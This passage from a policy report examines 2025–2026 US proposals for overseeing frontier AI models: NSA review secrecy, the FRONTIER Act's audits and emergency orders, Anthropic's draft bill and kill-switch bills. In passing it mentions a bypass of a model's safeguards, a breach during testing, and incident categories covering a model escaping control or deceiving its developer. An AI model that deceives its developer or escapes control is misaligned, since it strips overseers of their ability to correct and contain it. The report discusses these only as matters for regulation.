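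Her best opportunity would again be the rules, because Commerce would normally have to take comments on its definitions of a covered model and a substantial modification. Congress could remove that chance, even without mentioning the public, by writing the program into the Export Control Reform Act, where section 4821 would exempt it from that requirement. Officials might also try to avoid comments by treating the rules as part of a military function, since the NSA belongs to the Defense Department. A sentence requiring comments on the regulations, like the one in the Defense Production Act, would prevent both.

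Choosing the NSA limits what the public could learn. Under a 1959 law, no other statute can require the agency to disclose information about its activities, and courts have read this broadly in Freedom of Information Act cases. A request for the reasons behind a review would almost certainly fail. An office in the Commerce Department could also withhold trade secrets and classified material, but it would have to justify each omission.

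The NSA is well suited to judging whether a model can break into computers. It is less obviously suited to judging whether one can help with pathogens, and would presumably borrow experts from elsewhere in the government. It also has an interest in the result, because it gathers intelligence partly by exploiting flaws in foreign software, and a model that finds such flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous to others. Lau and colleagues report that the agency kept access to Mythos under a limited waiver while the Defense Department was in a dispute with Anthropic. Even honest reviewers might prefer to keep a strong model among "trusted partners" for longer than the public interest required, and nobody outside could check.

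### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

Gottheimer said in Washington on November 17 that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. These limits are the strongest practical reason for a closed process. Testing whether a model can design a working cyberattack requires comparing its attacks with the best ones known, many of which governments classify. Publishing a pathogen test could be dangerous, and developers could train their models to do well on any published benchmark, which would make the results worthless.

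Secrecy has advantages for companies too. A firm is less likely to volunteer a model for testing if it fears that rivals or the press will see the model's weaknesses, so a voluntary framework may not be possible without the June order's confidentiality terms. In the Anthropic case, publishing a full account of the bypass before the company had fixed it would have helped anyone who wanted to misuse Fable 5.

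The June episode also shows how a secret process can fail outsiders, who could not tell whether Commerce or Anthropic was right about the danger without seeing the government's assessment. Lutnick's letter referred to the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, but he did not publish the evidence. Anthropic said that the bypass had revealed only minor software flaws that other publicly available models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company. Kessler replied in July that the government makes its own independent assessments and that Commerce does this work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of its standards laboratory.

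The order also followed a bitter dispute earlier in 2026, in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security reported speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic and argued that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, the remedy and whether other models had similar weaknesses. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said that the approval requirements changed constantly and were "always a secret, even to the administration itself". OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, had just had to limit a release of its own, so Ball had an interest in clearer rules, though so did every other developer.

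Outsiders influenced the process even though it was closed. If the reports about Jassy are correct, the government learned of the bypass because the head of a large company could speak to a cabinet secretary. Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns and told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". The security experts who disagreed had to write an open letter after the models had gone offline. A public docket would have let both sides submit evidence on the same terms and required officials to answer it.

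In their letter, the four House members asked twelve questions, only three of which sought material that might be dangerous to publish: the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding, the technical evaluations, and the results for other models. The members offered to hold a classified roundtable if necessary. In the other nine, they asked which laws Commerce relied on, when it first contacted Anthropic, what the company would have to do to get the models back, who would decide, and whether other developers would get similar letters. Answering those would not have helped an attacker, and an AI law could require officials to publish such answers for every refusal.

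Expert boards, classified reviews and public participation are also most useful at different stages. A reviewer at the NSA can run the model, which an outside commenter cannot, and may find in a week something that a hundred commenters would miss. An advisory board like the one Sanders and Casar propose is better placed to judge whether the tests are good. It would normally have to meet in the open, though it could close sessions on classified subjects. But a board of AI experts might know little about the hospitals or banks where an attack would do damage. Public comments are slow and uneven, and most commenters will know less than the reviewers about any one model. Comments are more useful when an agency is deciding which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept, since a security clearance doesn't qualify anyone to make that last decision for other people.

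Nuclear licensing offers a precedent for letting outsiders see secret evidence. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, parties to a case can apply for clearance and see classified material if they need it to make their argument. A similar rule in an AI bill would let the microbiologist examine the pathogen test while the NSA's review was still open if she already held a clearance, since a new one usually takes longer than 60 days.

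## Audits and emergency orders in place of a license, 2026

Another group of proposals from 2026 would let a company release a frontier model without government approval. The company would have to publish a safety plan, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents, and officials could intervene only to address a grave danger. The approach has supporters in both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that both Democrats and Republicans support a mandatory framework for how companies develop and deploy the most advanced models.

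Outsiders would have no license applications to contest. They would have more to read than under the bills that assign testing to the NSA or the Energy Department, but officials would seldom have to make decisions about particular models.

### The June draft

On June 4, two days after Trump's order, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They asked for comments before introducing a bill, according to *AI Regulation in Development* by the law firm Haug Partners.

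The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and hire an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The IVO would have checked whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, and reported to the center. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury.

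The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft lists protections for employees who report violations but no power to stop a model. It mentions a request for public comment only once, for the Labor Department's work on data about AI and jobs. The Administrative Procedure Act would still have required comment on most binding rules about auditors.

The House Democrats' commission on AI, whose leaders include Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer, refused to support the draft. The commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

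### The FRONTIER Act and the developers it covers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower and tougher bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of the June draft's broader framework.

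In seven weeks, the bill's sponsors cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public registry of large developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They also gave the commerce secretary power to issue emergency orders and left out the whistleblower section. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, praised them for inviting scrutiny and adopting improvements. Outsiders therefore seem to have had some influence on the bill, though members of Congress, unlike agencies, do not have to answer the comments they receive.

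The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Every covered developer would have to publish a report with each new release and report incidents. A "large" developer would also have to publish a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. Only a "very large" developer would need a licensed IVO.

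The two higher categories depend on both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company must meet both thresholds, so a laboratory that spent billions but had no revenue would stay in the lowest category, where it could keep its safety plan private or have none, however capable its models were.

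A large developer could not lawfully develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This registration requirement would not work as a license, because the statement covers only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it. Critics could learn from the public list of registered companies who is working at this scale, but not what they are building.

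### What would go to public comment

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the auditors. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, so senators could not use a confirmation hearing to ask how strict the official planned to be. Romney's bill required Senate consent for a similar post.

Section 3(a) of the July bill requires the under secretary to make every regulation under section 553 of the APA. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls this "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority". The requirement would make it hard for officials to claim an exemption like the one for export controls. It adds less than the Defense Production Act's separate comment-period requirement, because section 553 has its own exceptions for military functions, foreign affairs and good cause.

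The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to set the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the conditions for licensing auditors, and the criteria for when a modified model needs a new report. In that time, a newly created office would have to propose the rules, collect comments and answer them. Comment periods would probably be short, which favours companies whose lawyers already follow the subject.

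Public comments could not lead the under secretary to lower the compute thresholds, because section 3(f) only allows the official to raise them by regulation. Lowering them would require a new law. The bill requires the under secretary to consider algorithmic advances, but those advances make smaller models more dangerous, which would be a reason to lower the thresholds. Altman had said in 2023 that such a threshold would have to fall. At least every two years, the under secretary would publish a decision, with reasons, on whether to raise the thresholds.

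The public might not see the tests either. An applicant for an auditor's license would submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary could grant the license only after finding every element adequate. The bill does not require these plans to be published or opened to comment. Expert panels could advise on granting or revoking a license, but the bill leaves their membership to the rules. The microbiologist from the earlier examples could therefore comment on the minimum requirements for all assessments but might never see the pathogen test an auditor uses.

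Fathom sees the flexibility as a strength, because the bill would let licensed auditors compete and improve their methods instead of fixing one method in law. But competition could also reward leniency, since the developer chooses the auditor. Credit-rating agencies, paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, gave top grades to mortgage securities that failed in 2008. The sponsors evidently had this problem in mind, because the bill would require auditors to show independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether they were still independent.

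An auditor would also have to make a nontechnical judgment. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A very useful model could therefore pass despite a considerable chance of disaster. A private firm would weigh the benefits against the risk, and the people who would bear that risk could influence the decision only by commenting on the general rules beforehand.

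### Which audit results the public would see

An IVO would assess a very large developer, including its internal use of models, at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not tone down the government's copy. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

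The public would see less of what happens after a bad report. The developer would have 14 days to tell the auditor how it meant to fix the problems, and the auditor would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes were adequate. That opinion would go to the under secretary, as would the urgent reports an auditor must file when it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, but the bill does not require anyone to publish either. Section 5(r) also exempts material that the under secretary receives under the audit provisions from the Freedom of Information Act. The public could therefore learn that an auditor had found a serious weakness but have no way to learn whether the auditor thought the developer had fixed it.

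The developer would make the redactions, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or its methods of preventing risk, and would have to describe and justify them. Outsiders could not challenge a redaction themselves, but the attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to the program, could ask the under secretary to review one in an assessment report. The under secretary would have 30 days to decide. A researcher who thought a developer had redacted too much would therefore do best to persuade a state attorney general to request a review.

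Licensed auditors, or IVOs, would be immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless a plaintiff proved by clear and convincing evidence that their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But with this immunity, a careless auditor would risk little beyond losing its license.

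### The emergency order

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then a final order lasting 90 days and renewable on new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

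The developer would have strong procedural rights. Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the developer would see all the information behind the order, and the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for it. The developer could apply at any time to have the order rescinded and would get an answer within 14 days.

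The bill does not provide for anyone else to be heard, before or after an order. That leaves out customers like those who lost access to Anthropic's models in June, who might want to explain how a shutdown affected them, and people who believe the secretary is about to lift an order too early.

Section 8 would still have been an improvement on the June episode. The secretary would have to put in writing the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and send Congress a copy within three days. He would also have to publish every final order, renewal and rescission, with redactions, but not provisional orders. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period. The public would then have been entitled to a document only if the secretary rescinded the order, not if he let it lapse.

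The bill would require a technical assessment before a final order only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". That gives the department a reason not to publish methods, because without them the secretary could act on judgment alone. If the department published none, the public could not check the government's reasoning against a known standard.

Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Challenges to a final order would go only to the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The bill does not restrict these suits to developers, so a customer who had lost access to a model might bring one under the APA. But the customer would have to wait for a final order, so Legion LegalTech's suit over the June controls would have come too soon. A person who sued over the secretary's refusal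 to issue an order would almost certainly lose under *Heckler v. Chaney*.

Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that bypassed Section 8, but the bill gives customers and critics no such right. The government might still defend an export letter like Lutnick's, since he relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models.

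The power would be weakest against open models. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It probably would not bind someone with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded the weights and altered them alone.

### The revisions of the autumn

The Hugging Face breach led some members to want more than reporting. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, sought a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, another Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act at once (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

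Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on November 19. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would replace the bill's ban on certain state rules with a federal minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. This could affect public participation as well as safety. The July text would have barred states from adding stricter disclosure duties or wider audits, while a federal minimum might let a state require companies to publish the auditors' follow-up opinions.

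The revisions also propose an Office of AI Security and corrective orders. Such orders could fill a gap in the July bill, which would require a developer to describe its response to an auditor's recommendations but has no clause plainly obliging it to carry them out. The licensing rules would, however, have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". If the company refused and the danger was serious but not imminent, officials could at most publish a warning. A corrective order would let them act before an emergency. Because it would be a decision about a particular company, it would also be the natural place for a right to submit evidence. Trahan had not released bill text by the end of November, and the wording will determine whether anyone but the developer could use that right.

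### Anthropic's draft and the kill switch

Anthropic shared its own draft bill with members of Congress that autumn. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. Developers would test models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to Commerce. Outside evaluators, registered with Commerce, would review the developers regularly and report any imminent risk on a specified list within 72 hours. If registration means only filing their details, the department could not reject a weak evaluator, and critics would have no license to challenge.

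The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm on the scale set in the FRONTIER Act, and only if that danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Baker Botts, a law firm, notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. The department could still use the power, because the test concerns what a model might do.

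Anthropic's plan would benefit the company by putting a judge between it and the next letter from a commerce secretary. It would also help outsiders, because court filings are normally public, although a judge can seal sensitive ones, and outsiders can ask to file a brief or to intervene. The judge may refuse, but would have an established rule for deciding, unlike the hearing officer whom the commerce secretary appoints under the FRONTIER Act. The danger is that going to court would delay action, though federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when the evidence is strong. Outsiders could not start the case, and a judge could do nothing about a model that Commerce had decided to leave alone.

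Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. After consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown in response to an incident. It would have to issue its rules within 90 days of enactment, half the time the FRONTIER Act allows, which would leave little room for public comment.

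The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If "system" means a particular model, a new model would have no earnings from the previous year, so the bill would not cover it in its first months on sale. The bill also would not cover the breach that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. That breach, the Hugging Face attack, began in a test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report of the attack, because it counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, including in internal use.

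| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | Commerce licenses them | Commerce licenses them for the largest developers | They register with Commerce | Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours for evaluators who find an imminent risk | 15 days |
| Who can stop a model | No such power | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Department of Homeland Security |
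| Danger that allows it | None | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The same figures, from fewer causes | A reportable incident |

Other proposals were less advanced. Reuters reported on a Senate draft in September, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, released a framework in October. Beyer, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican of the three, outlined a SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia uses the same name for a different proposal, so a supporter of "the SAFE AI Act" may mean either. It is too early to apply the participation questions to outlines like these, because a promised provision can be dropped before the bill is written, as the public database in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was.

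### When no application is ever pending

Suppose the company in the earlier examples releases its new model under the FRONTIER Act. By the release date, it must publish a report with its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The microbiologist could compare them with her own tests that day, without proving an interest or hiring a lawyer. Under a drug-style license, she would normally have to wait for the agency's reviews, and under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would publish nothing. The company could redact the pathogen results, which she needs most, but it would have to describe what it removed and why.

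If the company promised a pathogen evaluation in its framework and the report shows that it never did one, she has a good case. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the federal attorney general or an opted-in state attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each day of violation. Her claim resembles the nuclear intervenor's claim that an application omits something the rules require. She would depend on an official's willingness to bring the case, but she would not have to spend a year arguing it herself.

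If she thinks the evaluation was poor, she can petition the under secretary to change the rules on frameworks, which the under secretary must review every year. She could also challenge the auditor's license. The under secretary must revoke an IVO's license on finding that new technology has made its methods obsolete, or that models it verified do not meet the standard, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Her test results would be evidence for both findings, but the bill gives her no formal way to submit them, and revoking the license would not remove the model from the market.

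Her hardest case is one where the company followed its framework and the auditor was competent, but she still believes the model could help someone start an epidemic. The bill would let members of the public report "critical safety incidents" to Commerce. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and the model deceiving its developer in certain ways. Help with a pathogen falls under the fourth, which requires harm to have happened. Even a report that qualified might go unread, because the under secretary "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public.

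She could also write to the commerce secretary to request an emergency order. Under a licensing law, the company needs a decision before it can sell, so an official has to make one and explain it, and her evidence can at least make approval harder to justify. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company can sell the model unless the secretary intervenes, and he must justify any order he makes but need not explain why he made none. Her letter might prompt him to require an extra assessment of a very large developer, which section 5(h) allows at any time. Or she might receive only the brief answer that the APA requires when an agency denies a written request.

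Congress has dealt with this problem elsewhere without creating a license. Under section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone may petition the Environmental Protection Agency for certain rules and orders on chemicals. The agency has 90 days to respond and must publish its reasons if it refuses, and the petitioner may then sue. With a similar clause for emergency or corrective orders, the microbiologist could petition for an order and contest a refusal, and no company would have to delay a release while the agency decided.

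## Why Congress has enacted none of the proposals

By early December 2026, neither the full House nor the full Senate had voted on any bill to license frontier models or require approval before their release. Most of the bills stopped much earlier. A new bill goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold hearings and a *markup*, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the floor. If the chair doesn't schedule a markup, the bill can die without a vote.

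| Proposal | Date | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Commission Act (Bennet, Welch) | May 2023 | Expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025 |
| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (Warren, Graham) | July 2023 | Went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which took no action |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | One subcommittee hearing; never became a licensing bill |
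| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (Romney) | December 2024 | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee and expired two weeks later |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | September 2025 | Sponsors were still asking for a floor vote a year later |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | July 2026 | One sponsor sought a committee vote in September; Trahan outlined a rewrite in November |
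| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | September 2026 | Introduced in both chambers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | September 2026 | One senator's objection stopped it on the floor |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | November 2026 | Introduced in the House |

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill and the FRONTIER Act, neither of which includes a licensing requirement, competed with the licensing bills for the same votes.

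Two AI bills reached the Senate floor in September 2026 because their sponsors went around the committees. Both sponsors asked for *unanimous consent*, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. John Kennedy, who had doubted in 2023 that the Senate could write a well-designed AI law, proposed one of his own on September 16. It would have required every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch operated by the company, not the government. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay.

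Mark Warner tried the same procedure on September 29. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, and would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). This would have been approval before release only if the board could have used its standards to hold a model back. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Two days later, Warner told reporters that he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

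Cruz said that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". His concern about unanimous consent was fair, because a bill that skips committee also skips the hearing where its critics might testify. But he was negotiating his own bill in private with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) had to rely on an aide and lobbyists for its account of the bill's contents.

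Hawley and Blumenthal got much further with their GUARD Act, which would bar minors from using companion chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for it on April 30, 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Several parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after long chatbot use attended the markup, and senators adopted an amendment that narrowed the age checks. A licensing bill has no such audience, because it is meant to prevent harms that have mostly not happened yet. The chatbot bill still left committee with no floor vote scheduled.

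### Closed forums and rival committees

Blumenthal had hoped to have licensing legislation by the end of 2023. Schumer, then the majority leader, spent that autumn holding nine *AI Insight Forums*, where senators listened to invited guests in meetings closed to reporters and the public. Altman, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came to the first, on September 13, along with union and civil-rights leaders. Hawley refused to go, and Warren complained that it was closed. Schumer said afterwards that every guest raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, which was easy to agree to because he had not asked what the role should be.

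The forums were the closest Congress came to a national consultation on AI law, but only invited people could take part. People could at least submit letters for the record of Blumenthal's public hearings.

In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap based on the forums. It recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but there was "little follow up", according to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. The roadmap also asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, a question Altman, Marcus and Amodei had each answered for the Senate a year earlier. Several advocacy groups, including the AI Now Institute, replied with a "shadow report" that called for putting the public in charge.

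Several committees compete for control of the issue. The Warren–Graham bill went to Judiciary and Romney's to Commerce, while Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would put its testing program in the Energy Department, which a third committee oversees. Cruz introduced his own chatbot bill the week Judiciary voted on the GUARD Act. The House was no closer to licensing. Its bipartisan task force, led by Obernolte and Lieu, recommended in December 2024 that Congress proceed step by step through existing agencies.

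The best explanation for why Congress enacted none of the proposals in 2023 and 2024 is that lawmakers did not agree on a text. The largest companies were asking for some kind of license, the Biden administration was asking Congress to legislate, and senators from both parties had published plans. But the plans differed on basic matters, such as whether to regulate platforms or models, and no committee chair or party leader chose one and pushed it.

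The problem persisted in 2026, as the Cruz–Klobuchar talks show. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split over how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any markup would have to wait until the *lame duck*, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

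Under the version Reuters described, the commerce secretary could have required developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could have sent government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and the 2023 framework had left a similar question open about "sophisticated" models.

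### The companies change their position

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Cruz asked how harmful it would be to require prior government approval, as he said Europe did. Altman answered that it would be disastrous and that he wanted a single light-touch federal framework. Brad Smith, who had presented Microsoft's licensing plan to Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023, also testified.

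Altman's change of mind removed an argument that had impressed senators in 2023, because a senator who proposed a license in 2025 had to argue against the companies instead of quoting them in support. But it does not explain why Congress passed no licensing law in the previous two years, when OpenAI and Microsoft were on record in favour.

The industry was also spending more on politics. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, though these totals do not separate out lobbying on licensing. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates), had $100 million to spend. According to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, its largest donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen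 and Ben Horowitz. The super PAC spent more than $8 million in 2026 to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress.

A member of Congress who watched that race could reasonably conclude that sponsoring an AI safety law draws heavy campaign spending from opponents. But the same super PAC endorsed Josh Gottheimer in April 2026, and that September he still announced a bill that would make companies wait for the National Security Agency's review before releasing a model.

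OpenAI's position shifted again in June 2026. The day after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Altman went to Capitol Hill with a blueprint for federal oversight that included mandatory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. It was late in the session, and when a reporter asked Senator Maria Cantwell whether Congress could pass something that year, she said, "It's June." Semafor also reported that many Democrats preferred to wait for an election that might let them write the law themselves.

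In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for more government oversight, though not clearly for licensing. A mandatory review amounts to approval before release only if the company must wait for the result and the review can block the release. Anthropic's draft bill, the most specific company proposal that autumn, would let companies release models without asking first and leave the power to stop a model with a federal judge. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) said in December that it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

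On September 29, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. They acknowledged in it that writing these steps into law or regulation "may make sense" over time. The companies have therefore moved back towards federal rules since 2025, but they have not clearly returned to Altman's earlier request for a licensing agency.

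### A president who did not want a law

Trump's administration worked from the start to prevent AI rules rather than write them. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11 of that year. The order directed a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws, and states with "onerous" rules would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast.

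Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, defended the order before a House subcommittee in January 2026. He argued that a patchwork of state laws favours "deep-pocketed" companies, which can afford to comply everywhere (Lima-Strong (2026) published his testimony in *Transcript*). This resembles the critics' argument that a license would protect the first companies. On March 20 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would be hard to reconcile with a licensing agency.

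The September warnings did not change Trump's mind. On September 14, he wrote that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). He also said that existing law gave officials enough power, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a new bill. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to him. After lunch with the president and the technology executives on September 29, Johnson said that lawmakers would "further deliberate" but did not commit to any legislation.

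This is the strongest explanation for 2025 and 2026. Republicans controlled both chambers, so a chair who advanced a licensing bill would have used committee time on an idea that the head of the party had ridiculed. Not all Republicans shared his view. Thune thought that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without losing ground in the AI race, and Kennedy had a bill. The explanation also does not cover the two years under Biden.

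The administration did not oppose all controls on models. In June 2026, its commerce secretary sent a letter requiring a license for two of Anthropic's models. Because the administration can already do this, it may see little to gain from a statute such as the FRONTIER Act, which would require it to justify its orders.

### State laws take over the debate

From 2025, Congress argued less about what a federal agency should do and more about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI without one. That year's budget bill contained a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove on July 1, 2025. The vote left states free to act but created no federal duties.

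Preemption then became a condition for passing a federal law. Technology companies wanted a national rule mainly because it would displace state ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, their trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the association's own economist assumed the faster adoption. Many Democrats refused to give up state protections for weak federal ones, as when the House Democrats' commission rejected the June draft.

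Cruz objected that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He added that federal standards must deal with the "patchwork of state laws". The bill he was negotiating with Klobuchar would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. By November, Trahan was instead moving towards a federal floor that would displace only weaker state rules. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not accepted the change.

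A stronger federal agency does not make this bargain easier. If Congress created a licensing agency and displaced state law, a person who thought the agency had approved a dangerous model could no longer ask a state legislature for a stricter rule, so participation rights at the federal agency would matter more. The Senate draft that Reuters described would have let companies challenge the government in court, but Reuters mentioned no equivalent right for anyone else.

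### What the states did pass

State legislatures have been much more productive than Congress. The trade association counted 1,134 AI bills in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most have nothing to do with frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of those models.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state's emergency office of serious incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. It does not require a license or allow officials to block a release. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and it requires large developers to register with a state office, which this report distinguishes from licensing.

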